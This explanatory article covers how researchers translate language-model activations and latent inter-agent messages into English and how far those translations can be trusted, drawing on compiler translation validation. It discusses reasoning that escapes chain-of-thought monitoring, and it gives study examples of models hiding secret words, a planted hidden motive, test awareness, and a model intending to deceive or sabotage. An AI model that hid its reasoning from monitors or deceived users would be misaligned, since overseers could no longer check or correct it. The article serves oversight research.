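# Checking that readable translations of machine-internal messages preserve their meaning

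## What are machine-internal messages, and how are they turned into text?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and puts out text, but all the work in between is arithmetic on long lists of numbers. An internal message is one such list, or a short series of them, that a model uses itself or passes to another model without turning it into words. People cannot read these messages, so researchers have built tools that translate them into English. The newest of these tools are themselves language models and write fluent English, but it is hard to check whether that English means the same as the numbers, because nobody can read the original and compare.

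### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each one. The lists then go through a stack of layers. Each layer uses a token's list and the lists of earlier tokens to calculate an adjustment, which it adds to that token's list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, gives the list after layer n as hₙ = h₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δₙ, where h₀ is the starting list and each Δ is what one layer added. This running total for one token at one layer is called an activation.

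An invented model has two layers, activations that are lists of three numbers, and three possible next words. It has read "The capital of France is". To choose the next word, it multiplies the activation of the last token, "is", entry by entry with a fixed list for each word and sums the products. These lists are (1, 0, 1) for "Paris", (1, 0, −1) for "London" and (0, 1, 0) for "a".

| Stage | Activation | Score of "Paris" | Score of "London" | Score of "a" |
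|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 1 adds (2, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Layer 2 adds (0, 0, 2) | (2, 1, 2) | 4 | 0 | 1 |

A standard formula turns the last row into probabilities and gives "Paris" about 94%. With only three numbers, a reader can guess what some of them mean: the first seems to stand for "some capital city" and the third for "French, not British". Guessing fails for real activations, which have thousands of entries. Barez and colleagues explain that a single entry often responds to several unrelated concepts, and that a concept often corresponds to a direction that mixes many entries. A common but unproved hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than their activations have entries.

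### A model's own state, and messages between agents

One kind of internal message never leaves the model. A single pass through the layers allows a limited amount of computation, so models that work on hard problems write down intermediate results and read them back. This written working is called the chain of thought, and developers monitor it for signs of bad behaviour. Anything the model works out without writing down exists only as activations.

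Some designs let a model reason with less written text. The essay *Reflections on Neuralese* describes an early experiment on GPT-2 small, a tiny model by present standards, in which researchers fed the final activation (a vector, or list of numbers) directly back in as the next input instead of converting it to a word. The model then needed only about a third to a tenth as many reasoning steps for roughly the same performance. "Neuralese" is the common nickname for this kind of reasoning. The essay argues that most of these vectors may have no compact and faithful English translation, because a vector is worth feeding back only if it carries something that a word would have dropped.

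The other kind of internal message passes between agents, which are models that act on a task over many steps. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Interlat, a system in which one model, the planner, makes a plan and a second, the actor, acts on it. The planner sends its last-layer activation for every token of the plan, and a small trained adapter rescales these activations before the actor receives them. With further training, the planner can compress the message to as few as eight vectors. Du and colleagues cite an estimate that a written token can carry about 15 bits and one such vector about 40,000, but it is unknown how much of the vector's capacity holds anything meaningful.

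A model's own state usually comes with a transcript, the visible text that the model had read and written when the activation was taken, and a checker can compare some statements in a translation with it. The compressed Interlat message comes with no transcript of its plan, because the planner produces the message by feeding vectors back to itself and never writes the plan out.

### Reading off likely next words

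A rendering is the text that a tool offers as the translation of an internal message. The simplest rendering is a list of words. In the table above, the scores after layer 1 come from applying the model's final scoring step early, a method called the logit lens. They show a tie between "Paris" and "London", which layer 2 breaks. Barez and colleagues trace the method to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist.

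The logit lens is not trained separately. It uses a scoring step that the model learned to apply to last-layer activations, and middle layers may arrange the same information differently, so the words can come out garbled. A successor, the tuned lens, adds a small learned correction for each layer. It is trained to match the model's final prediction, so its output can drift towards the final answer and skip the intermediate steps. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, introduced a third version, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates how a small change in an activation would, on average, change what the model goes on to output. It still produces only single tokens, so, as Barez and colleagues point out, "photo" might refer to photoperiodism or to another concept that begins the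 same way.

### Answering questions about an activation

More ambitious tools use a language model to translate the activation. LatentQA was the forerunner of these tools, and Barez and colleagues describe its training procedure. An off-the-shelf model writes an instruction, for example to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris", together with a question and answer about how the assistant will behave after receiving it. The model under study reads the instruction, and the researchers save an activation. Another model then learns to give the right answer from only the activation and the question.

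Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened this recipe. Their oracles learn from about a million examples of three sorts: questions about a model's standing instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text (is the sentiment positive?), and prediction of the tokens just before or after the stretch that the activations came from. To insert an activation v, they put a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt and, after the oracle's second layer, replace the placeholder's own activation h with

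h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The formula keeps the direction of v and throws its length away. Two activations that differ only in length therefore get the same answer, whatever the difference meant to the model that produced them.

The oracles can extract information that appears nowhere in the text. In one test, researchers had trained models to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that examines a model's internals. In another test, the models had learned facts about fictional people, and the oracle was given only activations from a prompt containing the person's name. It recovered about 14% of the facts from the open models and 35% from Claude Haiku 3.5. Both rates are well above what an untrained model achieves, but far too low to rely on any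 single answer.

An oracle's training explains its typical errors. Most of it rewards correct answers about text, so the oracle can do well through text inversion, a shortcut in which it reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and answers from that, as anyone with the transcript could. *Reflections on Neuralese* gives the example of two models asked for secure code, one that intends to comply and one that intends to deceive the user while writing it. A translator that recovers only the context will give the same translation for both.

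The oracles were also never trained to express uncertainty, and Karvonen and colleagues observed that the oracles often answer when their confidence is low. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) identifies vagueness as another fault, meaning answers so generic that nothing could refute them. An oracle trained on more pointed questions about a model's reasoning made more specific statements, which Bauer and colleagues think gave the graders more to mark as invented.

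Their results also show that an oracle's answers can be much less accurate than its internal scores. On a task about detecting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, because it tends to say "No" to everything. Yet when cases were ranked by how strongly the oracle internally favored "Yes" over "No", a true case ranked above a false one 83% of the time. Bauer and colleagues also improved accuracy on the secret-word task by drawing ten answers per item and keeping only the items where at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but four in five items were left unanswered.

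### Writing a free description

A verbalizer takes an activation and writes a description of it, without being given a question to answer. It can't be trained on correct descriptions, because nobody knows what an activation means. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) instead pairs the verbalizer with a reconstructor, a model that rebuilds the activation from the description, and trains the two together to make the rebuilt activation match the original.

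That goal rewards wording that helps the reconstructor. It has no term for truth, so it does not penalize false details that leave the reconstruction intact. Anthropic gives the example of a rendering that falsely stated that the context contained phrases like "Wearing my white jacket". Fluent, false statements of this kind are called confabulations. This one was easy to catch by checking the transcript. Statements about what the model was planning or suspecting can't be checked that way, and Anthropic warns that they could be confabulated too. Its researchers look for recurring themes in the renderings, give little weight to single statements, and seek confirmation by independent methods.

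### How much models work in vectors in late 2026

Every language model computes in activations, so the change is in how much work a model does without writing it down. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique in OpenAI's Astra model would make it reveal less of its thinking. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, identifies the reported technique as recurrent depth, in which activations go through some of the same layers repeatedly before the model produces a word. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this, and replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. If so, Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. Hashim calls the change a very small but potentially significant step towards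 neuralese.

OpenAI's researchers have given inconsistent explanations for the drop in monitorability. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak of the company's alignment team attributed it to greater intelligence, not to changes in architecture. But *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), which the company published in November and Korbak co-authored, reports that better text prediction and some architectural changes both improve reasoning without a chain of thought. The study relies on what it calls imperfect proxies, but it predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale. On December 5, draganover (2026) collected further evidence for the link with text prediction in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. If that link holds, unwritten reasoning will grow even at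 companies that never use recurrent depth.

Agents still communicated mostly in words when Du and colleagues presented Interlat as a feasibility study in 2025. So for now, most of the demand is for translating a model's own internal state into text.

### When a rendering is worse than none

A doubtful translation can be worse than no translation. Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation as the share of people's predictions about a model that are correct with the explanation, minus the share that are correct without it, and this difference can be negative.

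Relying on renderings can make a reader less accurate, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model secretly suspects a test in 1 conversation out of 100, and renderings are right 95% of the time whether or not the model suspects one. In 10,000 conversations, the renderings would flag 95 of the 100 real cases, but also 495 of the 9,900 others. A reader who believes every rendering would be right 95% of the time, compared with 99% for a reader who has no renderings and always answers "no suspicion".

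The second reader misses all 100 real cases, so an alarm with many false positives is still worth having if someone can follow up the 590 flags and find the 95 that are real. Without that check, no one can tell which flags are real, and five in six are false. A translation that raises no alarm also carries a risk, because a reassured reader may stop there, whereas someone with no translation knows that the message is unread and may test the model's behaviour instead.

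Real figures have the same difficulty. Anthropic reports that awareness of being tested appeared in renderings on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. The contrast is suggestive, but the true rates are unknown. Renderings have proved useful where the truth was known. In a game where Anthropic had planted a hidden motive in a model, auditors with a verbalizer found it 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without one.

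### Guarantee, measurement and impression

How far to trust a translation depends on whether it is supported by a guarantee, a measurement or an impression. A guarantee covers every case of a stated kind, under stated assumptions. It comes from a proof, or from a checker that never accepts a wrong translation and has accepted this one. A measurement is a score on a sample, such as the 94.3% reported by Bauer and colleagues. That figure applies to secret words and to items on which the oracle's answers agreed, and it does not identify which of the answers kept are wrong. How much it tells us about a different question and a different model is a matter of judgement. An impression is a reader's sense that the text is coherent and fits what the model did. It is weak evidence here because language models are very good at producing plausible text. Barez and colleagues draw a related distinction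 between plausible explanations, which seem reasonable to people, and faithful ones, which reflect the model's actual computation.

A guarantee can also be about the wrong thing. With the logit lens, anyone can redo the multiplication and confirm that "Paris" and "London" both score 2 after layer 1. This fully verifies the scoring step's output for this activation, but doesn't show whether the model was, in any useful sense, undecided between the two cities.

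## What would it take for a text to mean the same as an internal message?

Checking a translation requires a standard for what makes it correct. There are several candidate standards for internal messages, and a text can meet one and fail another. One is whether people in the sender's situation would usually write that text. Others are whether the text would leave the receiver with the same beliefs as the original message, or make the receiver act in the same way. Two more don't involve the receiver: whether the text is true of the message, and how much of the message it covers. Verbalizers are trained on yet another standard, which is whether a reconstructor can rebuild the message from the text.

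### Same belief or same action

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studied small neural networks that send each other vectors while playing cooperative games. In one game, two cars that cannot see each other have to cross an intersection without colliding. The cars might report their coordinates at every step, or only announce when they enter and leave the intersection, and the vectors alone do not show which. Ordinary machine translation learns from pairs of sentences that mean the same, but no such pairs exist for English and the networks' vectors. People can play the same games, though, so their messages and the networks' vectors refer to the same situations.

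Within a game, the meaning of a message could be the belief it gives a listener about the speaker's situation, or the action it leads the listener to take. Andreas and colleagues use an example with three shapes to show that these two definitions can give different results. One shape is large and has few sides. The other two have many sides, and one is a large hexagon while the other is small. One language has a name for each shape, while the other has only the words "few" and "many". The listener hears a word for one of the shapes and has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match its size.

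A translator could render "hexagon" in the poorer language as "many" or "few". "Many" gives the listener the more accurate belief but doesn't specify the size. "Few" is false of a hexagon, but it guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever, so a translator designed only to produce the right action has to choose the false word. Andreas and colleagues chose belief as their standard because they wanted people to form true beliefs about what the networks were doing.

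### The belief criterion

Call the speaker's observation xₐ, the listener's observation x_b and the message z. The listener starts with some idea of which situations are likely, and knows how often a speaker in each situation would send z. Bayes' rule then gives the belief

β(z, x_b) = p(xₐ | z, x_b) = p(z | xₐ) p(xₐ, x_b) / Σ p(z | x′ₐ) p(x′ₐ, x_b),

where the sum runs over every situation x′ₐ that the speaker might be in. The result is a list of probabilities, one per situation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a second such list, β′, is from the first:

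D_KL(β ‖ β′) = Σ β(x) log(β(x) / β′(x)).

It is zero when the two beliefs are identical and grows as they separate. A message should mean the same in every context, so the final score of a candidate translation z′ is an average,

q(z, z′) = E[ D_KL( β(z, X_b) ‖ β(z′, X_b) ) | z, z′ ],

taken over the situations in which both messages could plausibly occur. The best translation is the candidate with the lowest q. Summing over all situations would take too long, so Andreas and colleagues estimate q from random samples.

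Take a message about a door, in a single context. The receiver begins with a probability of 0.5 that the door is locked, and the message raises this to 0.9. One text would raise it to 0.97 instead. The divergence is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.97) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.03) ≈ −0.067 + 0.120 = 0.053 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. The table compares this text with three others. Its last column is explained below.

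| Text | Probability of "locked" after reading it | Divergence D (nats) | √(2D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The door is almost certainly locked" | 0.97 | 0.053 | 0.33 |
| "The door is probably locked" | 0.7 | 0.116 | 0.48 |
| "There is a door" | 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.86 |
| "The door is locked, without any doubt" | 1 | infinite | no bound |

"Almost certainly" is the best of the four translations, although it overstates the case. The text that removes all doubt gets an infinite penalty because it rules out a possibility that the message allows.

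### What a small divergence guarantees

Andreas and colleagues proved that a translation with a small q can't lower the listener's expected reward by much, even though q is defined without reference to actions. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the listener always picks the action with the highest expected reward given its belief. If q is at most D, the translation lowers the listener's expected reward by at most √(2D) compared with the original message.

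The proof uses the total variation distance δ, the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two beliefs. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward of any fixed action differs by at most δ between the beliefs. Let A be the best action under the original belief and B the best action under the translated belief. A's expected reward is at most δ lower under the translated belief than under the original. Under the translated belief, B does at least as well as A. B's expected reward is at most δ lower under the original belief than under the translated one. Choosing B instead of A therefore loses at most 2δ in expected reward under the original belief. Pinsker's inequality gives δ ≤ √(D/2), so the loss is at most √(2D). Jensen's inequality extends this bound from one context to the average over contexts.

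The theorem's guarantee is loose. For the 0.97 text, δ is 0.07, so the true limit on the loss is 0.14, but the theorem's limit is 0.33. Once D reaches half a nat, the theorem guarantees nothing, because it allows the loss of the entire reward.

The closest text also isn't the best one for every decision. Suppose the receiver can try the door, which is worth 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is locked, or take a detour worth 0.05 for certain. After the original message, trying the door is worth 0.1 on average, so the receiver tries it. The 0.97 text lowers that estimate to 0.03, so the receiver takes the detour, which is worth 0.05 less on average than trying the door. The 0.7 text has the larger divergence but causes no loss, because the receiver still tries the door. If the detour is worth 0.2 instead, the 0.97 text is better. It leads the receiver to take the detour, as the original message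 does, while the 0.7 text leads the receiver to try the door and lose 0.1 on average. Matching beliefs makes most sense when nobody knows in advance which decisions the text will be used for, as is usually the case for people who oversee an AI system.

A second result covers people who play the same game differently. In the driving game, some players might give their absolute position and others their position relative to something else. Suppose the groups never use the same messages, and only one group's messages match the networks' beliefs exactly. The belief criterion then translates every vector into that group's language, however few people speak it. A conventional criterion picks the text people most often produce where the vector occurs, so it would choose the common phrase whether or not it was informative.

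### How the criterion did in three games

Andreas and colleagues tested the criterion on three games. In two, both players see a pair of colours or bird photographs, and the speaker has to indicate one of the pair. For the third, the driving game, they recorded 382 games between paid workers who sent each other messages of one to three words. The translator chose from a fixed stock of human phrases. For the birds, these were the 50 most frequent two-word phrases in people's descriptions. A simulated human listener then read the phrase and guessed which of two situations the speaker was in. It agreed with real people's judgements 83% of the time on colours and 77% on birds and driving.

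*Translating Neuralese* gives these shares of correct guesses, where a coin toss would score 0.50:

| Where the listener's phrase came from | Colours | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's vector, translated by the conventional criterion | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Network's vector, translated by the belief criterion | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Human speaker, no translation | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

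The translated networks did slightly better than human speakers on colours. Andreas and colleagues infer that the networks had found a more effective way to describe colours, and that translation preserved it. The best translation on driving did only seven points better than a coin toss.

Translating English into the networks' language preserved less meaning. With the belief criterion, the networks guessed correctly 73% of the time on colours and 60% on birds, compared with 100% and 95% when they received messages in their own language.

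The driving experiments also included a behavioural test, in which a network drove alongside a replayed human game and received translations of the human's messages. It finished the task 67% of the time with either translation criterion and 64% of the time with random translations, while two networks that shared a language finished 71% of the time. Completion rates therefore barely distinguished careful translations from random ones. Average reward was more sensitive, at 1.54 for the belief criterion, 1.35 for random translations and 1.93 for the shared language.

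The criterion is hard to apply to language models because it requires a list of the situations the sender might be in and the probability of every message in each of them. A game supplies the list, and Andreas and colleagues could estimate the probabilities by watching the players. Nobody can list the situations that a language model might be representing, and a rendering is composed freely rather than chosen from a fixed set of phrases. The formula also uses the belief of an ideal listener who applies Bayes' rule, which could differ from what the receiving network computes.

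### True and informative

The divergence combines overstatement and omission in a single number, so the score alone does not show that the 0.97 text overstates the message while the 0.7 text leaves some of it out. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) presents a framework that separates the two faults.

The starting point is a truth relation, the set of all pairs (h, c) in which the text c is true of the activation h. This relation is many-to-many. Denamganaï considered using a probability distribution over texts instead, but a distribution can't distinguish between several texts all being true and only one being true when nobody knows which.

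Whatever follows from a true text is also true. If "the user asks about trademark law" is true of an activation, then so are "the user asks about law" and "the model is processing text". The last is true of every activation, so a verbalizer that only had to avoid false statements could output it every time without making a mistake.

Denamganaï therefore also defines the informativeness of a text c as

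I(c) = −log μ(c),

where μ(c) is the share of activations that c is true of. Suppose that one activation in 1,024 comes from a conversation about trademark law and one in 32 from a conversation about law of any kind. With logarithms to base 2, the trademark text carries 10 bits, the law text 5 bits, and "the model is processing text" none. The informativeness of independent claims adds up.

A false text can be very informative in this sense. Adding "and mentions a white jacket" raises a text's score by making it true of fewer activations, even if no jacket is mentioned. The goal is therefore the most informative text among those that are true. Similar wording can't replace either requirement, because changing just "trademark" to "copyright" can make a true text false. A paraphrase can also stay true after replacing nearly every word.

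*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) makes the same distinction between errors that lose information from the activation and errors that add plausible details the activation does not support. Strictly, a text means the same as a message only if it includes everything in the message and adds nothing false.

A more modest aim is for the text to contain nothing false. This standard is one-way, since the message must support everything in the text, but the text can leave out parts of the message. Compiler engineers use a one-way standard called refinement, under which the translated program may do only what the original allowed. The problem for oversight is that a true text can omit something important. "The model is writing a login page" may be true of a model that is also planning to leave a security hole in it. If the text doesn't mention sabotage, a reader can't tell whether there is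 none or the verbalizer left it out. One remedy would be to require completeness on a short list of subjects, so that omitting any of them counts as a denial and can be false.

### What settles whether a claim is true

Denamganaï distinguishes three kinds of claims by what determines whether they are true: the transcript, the activation, or only the model's whole computation. The two-layer model from the previous section illustrates all three. After layer 1, its activation for "The capital of France is" was (2, 1, 0), where the first number stands for "some capital city". Suppose that "The capital of England is" produces the same activation there.

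- "The text mentions France" is a claim that the transcript settles. The activation does not, because (2, 1, 0) would be the same for England.
- "Paris and London have equal scores so far" is a claim that the activation settles, for anyone who knows the model's scoring step. Someone who has only the transcript can't tell.
- "The model will answer Paris" depends on the rest of the computation. Layer 2 also reads the activations of earlier tokens, including the one for "France", so (2, 1, 0) alone does not determine the answer.

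A verbalizer that receives (2, 1, 0) might still write "the text asks for the capital of France". This would be a guess for both prompts, and correct for only one. A true claim in a rendering can thus come from the verbalizer's general knowledge rather than from the message. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the technical paper on Anthropic's method, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) say the most worrying possibility is that the verbalizer could infer more than the activation encodes and describe structure that is not there.

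For claims that the transcript settles, Denamganaï proves that the transcript is a ceiling. Let Y be the truth or falsity of such a claim, T the transcript, h the activation and Z the rendering. Then

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T),

where I here stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The reason is that the verbalizer sees only the activation, and the activation depends on the conversation only through the transcript. Neither step can add information about the conversation. A rendering may be quicker to read than a long transcript, but someone who has fully understood the transcript learns nothing more about such claims from it.

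A rendering therefore helps oversight mostly through claims that the transcript can't confirm or rule out, such as what the model plans or suspects. Activations can help check these claims because they also carry traces of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and so of any disposition that training instilled. Denamganaï asks, as one example, whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer. If the prompt suggests D and the model answers D, the transcript looks the same whether the model followed the hint or would have chosen D anyway. Running the model again without the hint can tell the two cases apart.

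No such rerun is available for most claims about plans and suspicions. Researchers call the general problem of finding out what a model knows, when nobody can check its answer independently, "eliciting latent knowledge". Because of this difficulty, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* uses "implausible" rather than "false" for a rendering that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. Nobody can entirely rule out that the model's computation had something to do with dogs.

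### How much of a message fits into a text

Short texts cannot preserve all the information in every possible activation. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two open models that Denamganaï studied, has activations of 3,584 numbers. At 16 bits per number, an activation can hold up to 3,584 × 16 = 57,344 bits. A text of 150 tokens from a vocabulary of about 152,000 can hold at most 150 × log₂ 152,000 ≈ 2,580 bits, or 4.5% as much. There are far more possible activations than texts of that length, so many activations would have to share a text. The verbalizers of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can write up to about 500 tokens, which would raise the limit to about 8,600 bits with the same vocabulary.

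Both figures are upper limits, and neither measures meaning. A model never produces most of the activations that 57,344 bits could describe, and small changes in the last digits may not affect anything it does. Fluent English uses only a tiny fraction of possible token sequences. The calculation rules out an exact text for every possible vector, but not a short text that preserves everything that matters to the receiver.

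A rendering can get around the limit by quoting the prompt, if the prompt is no longer than 150 tokens. An activation depends only on the model's weights and the text the model has read so far, so anyone who has the model can run it on the quoted prompt and regenerate all 57,344 bits. This does not contradict the calculation, because prompts of that length can produce no more different activations than there are prompts.

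Such a quotation does very well on most of the standards above. "The model has read the following words" is true, applies to very few activations, and allows perfect reconstruction. But it explains nothing about how the model interpreted those words.

This is the counterpart of text inversion in activation oracles, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it input inversion. They observed partial inversion, in which renderings sometimes quote whole sentences from the context. The reconstructor begins as a copy of the model's own early layers, so it can process a quotation much as the model did. Full inversion was impossible in their setting because they trained on contexts longer than the 500-token limit, but they warn that stronger optimization could worsen the problem. The reconstruction score would not reveal it because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026)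 points out, that score compares vectors rather than claims.

A better test is to hold the text constant and change the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment with three altered copies of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. All three received the same user message, and the verbalizer, which had been trained on the unaltered model, gave a different answer for each. Since the input was the same each time, the verbalizer can't have just been rewriting it. The differences must come from the activations, although that alone does not make the answers correct.

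### Could incompatible translations both be right?

All these standards assume that there is a fact about what the message means. In *Word and Object*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1960) argued that for much of language there is no such fact. He imagines a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit". Further tests can confirm that speakers assent to "Gavagai?" when a rabbit is in view and dissent when none is. But the word might still refer to whole rabbits, brief stages in a rabbit's life, or attached rabbit parts. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part of one.

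The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but would first need to identify the speakers' phrase for "is the same as". If the phrase the linguist picks really means "is a stage of the same animal as", the answers fit rabbit stages as well as they fit rabbits. Every choice about one word can be offset by choices about others. Quine concludes that people could write translation manuals that contradict one another yet all fit everything the speakers say or would say. Beyond the sentences whose translation observation settles, he argues, there is not even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about".

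*On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* (2005) divides Quine's indeterminacy thesis into two claims: conflicting translations can fit all observable data, and no fact decides between them. It counts the thesis among the most disputed in contemporary philosophy. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* replies that indeterminacy is a matter of degree and is probably not very high.

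Quine's linguist can observe only behaviour, whereas researchers studying an AI model can read and alter any number inside it and rerun it as often as they like. This internal evidence can rule out translation manuals that behaviour alone would allow. Quine rejected such evidence on principle: "To look deep into the subject's head would be inappropriate even if feasible". His reason was that language is a social practice, so its meanings have to lie in what a community can observe, not in one speaker's private wiring. That reason does not apply to internal messages, because an activation belongs to no community's language and the private wiring is what the translation is about.

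Access to a model's activations may not rule out every rival translation. Quine considers a bilingual speaker in whom a sentence and its translation correspond to the same state of the nerves. He replies that this shows only how one bilingual matches up the two languages, and that another could match them differently and speak both just as well. Verbalizers resemble such bilinguals. A researcher may find a direction in the activations that responds to rabbits, but has to name it by looking at the inputs that activate it, and any input that involves rabbits also involves rabbit stages and rabbit parts. Denamganaï proves that consistently swapping the meanings of texts leaves every round-trip score unchanged.

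How much this matters depends on which claims are being compared. "The model suspects a test" and "the model suspects nothing" should predict different behaviour under some change to the prompt or the activations, so researchers with access to the internals have a real chance of deciding between them. "The model intends to deceive the user" and "the model is playing a character who intends to deceive the user" are closer to Quine's "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part", two translations that fit the same evidence. They might predict different behaviour when the prompt tells the model to drop the character. If they predict the same behaviour under that change and every other, a developer who wants to predict the model can use either.

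## How do compilers check a translation, and what does the check depend on?

A compiler translates a human-readable program into machine instructions. Compilers are large programs with bugs of their own, which can silently turn a correct program into a wrong one. Engineers have developed ways to check translations, and some of them give guarantees. These guarantees depend on both languages having a defined meaning, which activations and English sentences about them don't have in the same sense.

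### Checking each translation instead of the translator

One way to trust a compiler is to prove that it translates every program correctly. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) describes the larger part of such a proof for Compcert, a compiler for most of the C language. These proofs take years, and every change to the compiler requires redoing part of the proof.

Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman (1998), in *Translation Validation*, proposed leaving the compiler unproved and checking its output after every run. Their checker compares the original program (the source) with the translated one (the target) and ignores how the compiler got from one to the other. It produces either a proof that the target correctly implements the source or a counterexample, which is a scenario where the two behave differently. The method needs five ingredients:

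- a common semantic framework, meaning one mathematical language that can describe both programs;
- a definition of "correct implementation" in that framework, which they state as a refinement relation;
- a proof method for showing that the relation holds between two given programs;
- an analyzer that finds the proof automatically;
- a simple proof checker that goes through the finished proof.

The analyzer doesn't need to be simple or reliable, because the proof checker examines every step again. Pnueli and colleagues wanted the proof checker to be simple enough that people could almost verify it by reading it.

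Pnueli and colleagues tested their method on a compiler from SIGNAL, a language for control systems, to C. One example program reads a number, counts down to 1 and then reads the next number. In SIGNAL, each number in the countdown is a single step. The C version takes several smaller steps to produce it and uses extra variables, so the two programs look different most of the time. The check therefore compares them only when the C program reaches one specific line, where the shared variables should have the same values.

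A mapping between the two programs' states defines this comparison. For each shared variable, it can keep the value or declare the variable absent at that moment, but it can't change the value. Otherwise a program that counted 3, 7, 1 instead of 3, 2, 1 would pass under a mapping that changed 7 to 2. A badly chosen mapping could still hide errors. SIGNAL programs may idle, so a mapping that declared every variable absent at every moment would make any C program look like a correct program that is idling.

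The target refines the source if everything the target can do, seen through the mapping, is something the source could have done. Leroy writes this as

for every behaviour B, if C ⇓ B then S ⇓ B,

where S is the source, C is the compiled program and ⇓ means "can behave as". The converse need not hold, because many languages leave some choices to the compiler. C, for example, does not fix the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression.

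A weaker standard is to preserve one chosen property. Leroy's example is a program that should print a prime number. If the source prints 7 and the target prints 11, the target still has the property, although it does not refine the source. A translation can fail this standard in fewer ways, but a user who later cares about a different property has to check the translation again.

### Who checks the checker?

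A validator, the program that checks a translation, can have bugs too. Leroy's solution is to prove that whenever the validator accepts a pair of programs, the target preserves the meaning of the source. A new compiler can then run the old one, pass the result to the validator, and report an error unless the validator accepts. The new compiler is as trustworthy as one with a full correctness proof, because it releases only programs that the validator has accepted. The proof doesn't depend on how the old compiler works, so that compiler could be anything, including an AI model. The approach saves work if the validator is simpler than the compiler.

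The proof doesn't show how often the validator accepts translations. A validator that rejected every translation could also be proved correct, so engineers try validators on real programs to see whether they are useful.

A compiler for quantum computers shows the difference between proving a method and checking its results. *Latency-Preserving Rewrites and Translation Validation for Dynamic Quantum Circuits* (Malarchick, 2026) describes qlin, whose validator has a soundness proof checked by computer in Lean. The validator accepted all 976 outputs that Malarchick submitted. A rival method had a soundness proof on paper, but its code contained a mistake. After the method optimized one small program, a bit that should have been 1 about half the time was never 1.

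### One replacement, right or wrong

The result of the check depends heavily on how the source language is defined. For example, suppose a compiler replaces (x × 2) / 2 with x, where x is an unsigned 8-bit number (0 to 255). If x is 200, then x × 2 is 400, which does not fit into 8 bits.

In some languages, a number that is too large wraps around, so 400 becomes 400 − 256 = 144, and half of that is 72. The replacement returns 200 instead. It is wrong for every x from 128 upwards, because the source returns x − 128 for those values.

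Other languages leave the result of an overflow undefined. LLVM, a framework on which many compilers are built, lets a program mark a multiplication as one that will never overflow. If it overflows anyway, the result is "poison", a placeholder for a value about which the language promises nothing. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, give the refinement rule for LLVM, which has three cases for each input:

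- If the source does something with no defined outcome at all, such as dividing by zero, the target may do anything.
- If the source returns poison, the target may return any value, but must not do something like dividing by zero.
- If the source returns a defined value, the target must return the same value.

Under this rule, replacing the marked version of (x × 2) / 2 with x is correct. When x is below 128, both return x. When x is 128 or more, the source returns poison, so the replacement may return any value, including 200 when x is 200.

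| Source | Target | Overflow | Result at x = 200 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x × 2) / 2 | x | wraps | 72 becomes 200 | wrong |
| (x × 2) / 2 | x | undefined | poison becomes 200 | correct |
| x | (x × 2) / 2 | wraps | 200 becomes 72 | wrong |
| x | (x × 2) / 2 | undefined | 200 becomes poison | wrong |

The reverse replacement fails under both definitions because the source guarantees 200 and the target doesn't. A compiler may choose among the results the source allows, but it can't add others.

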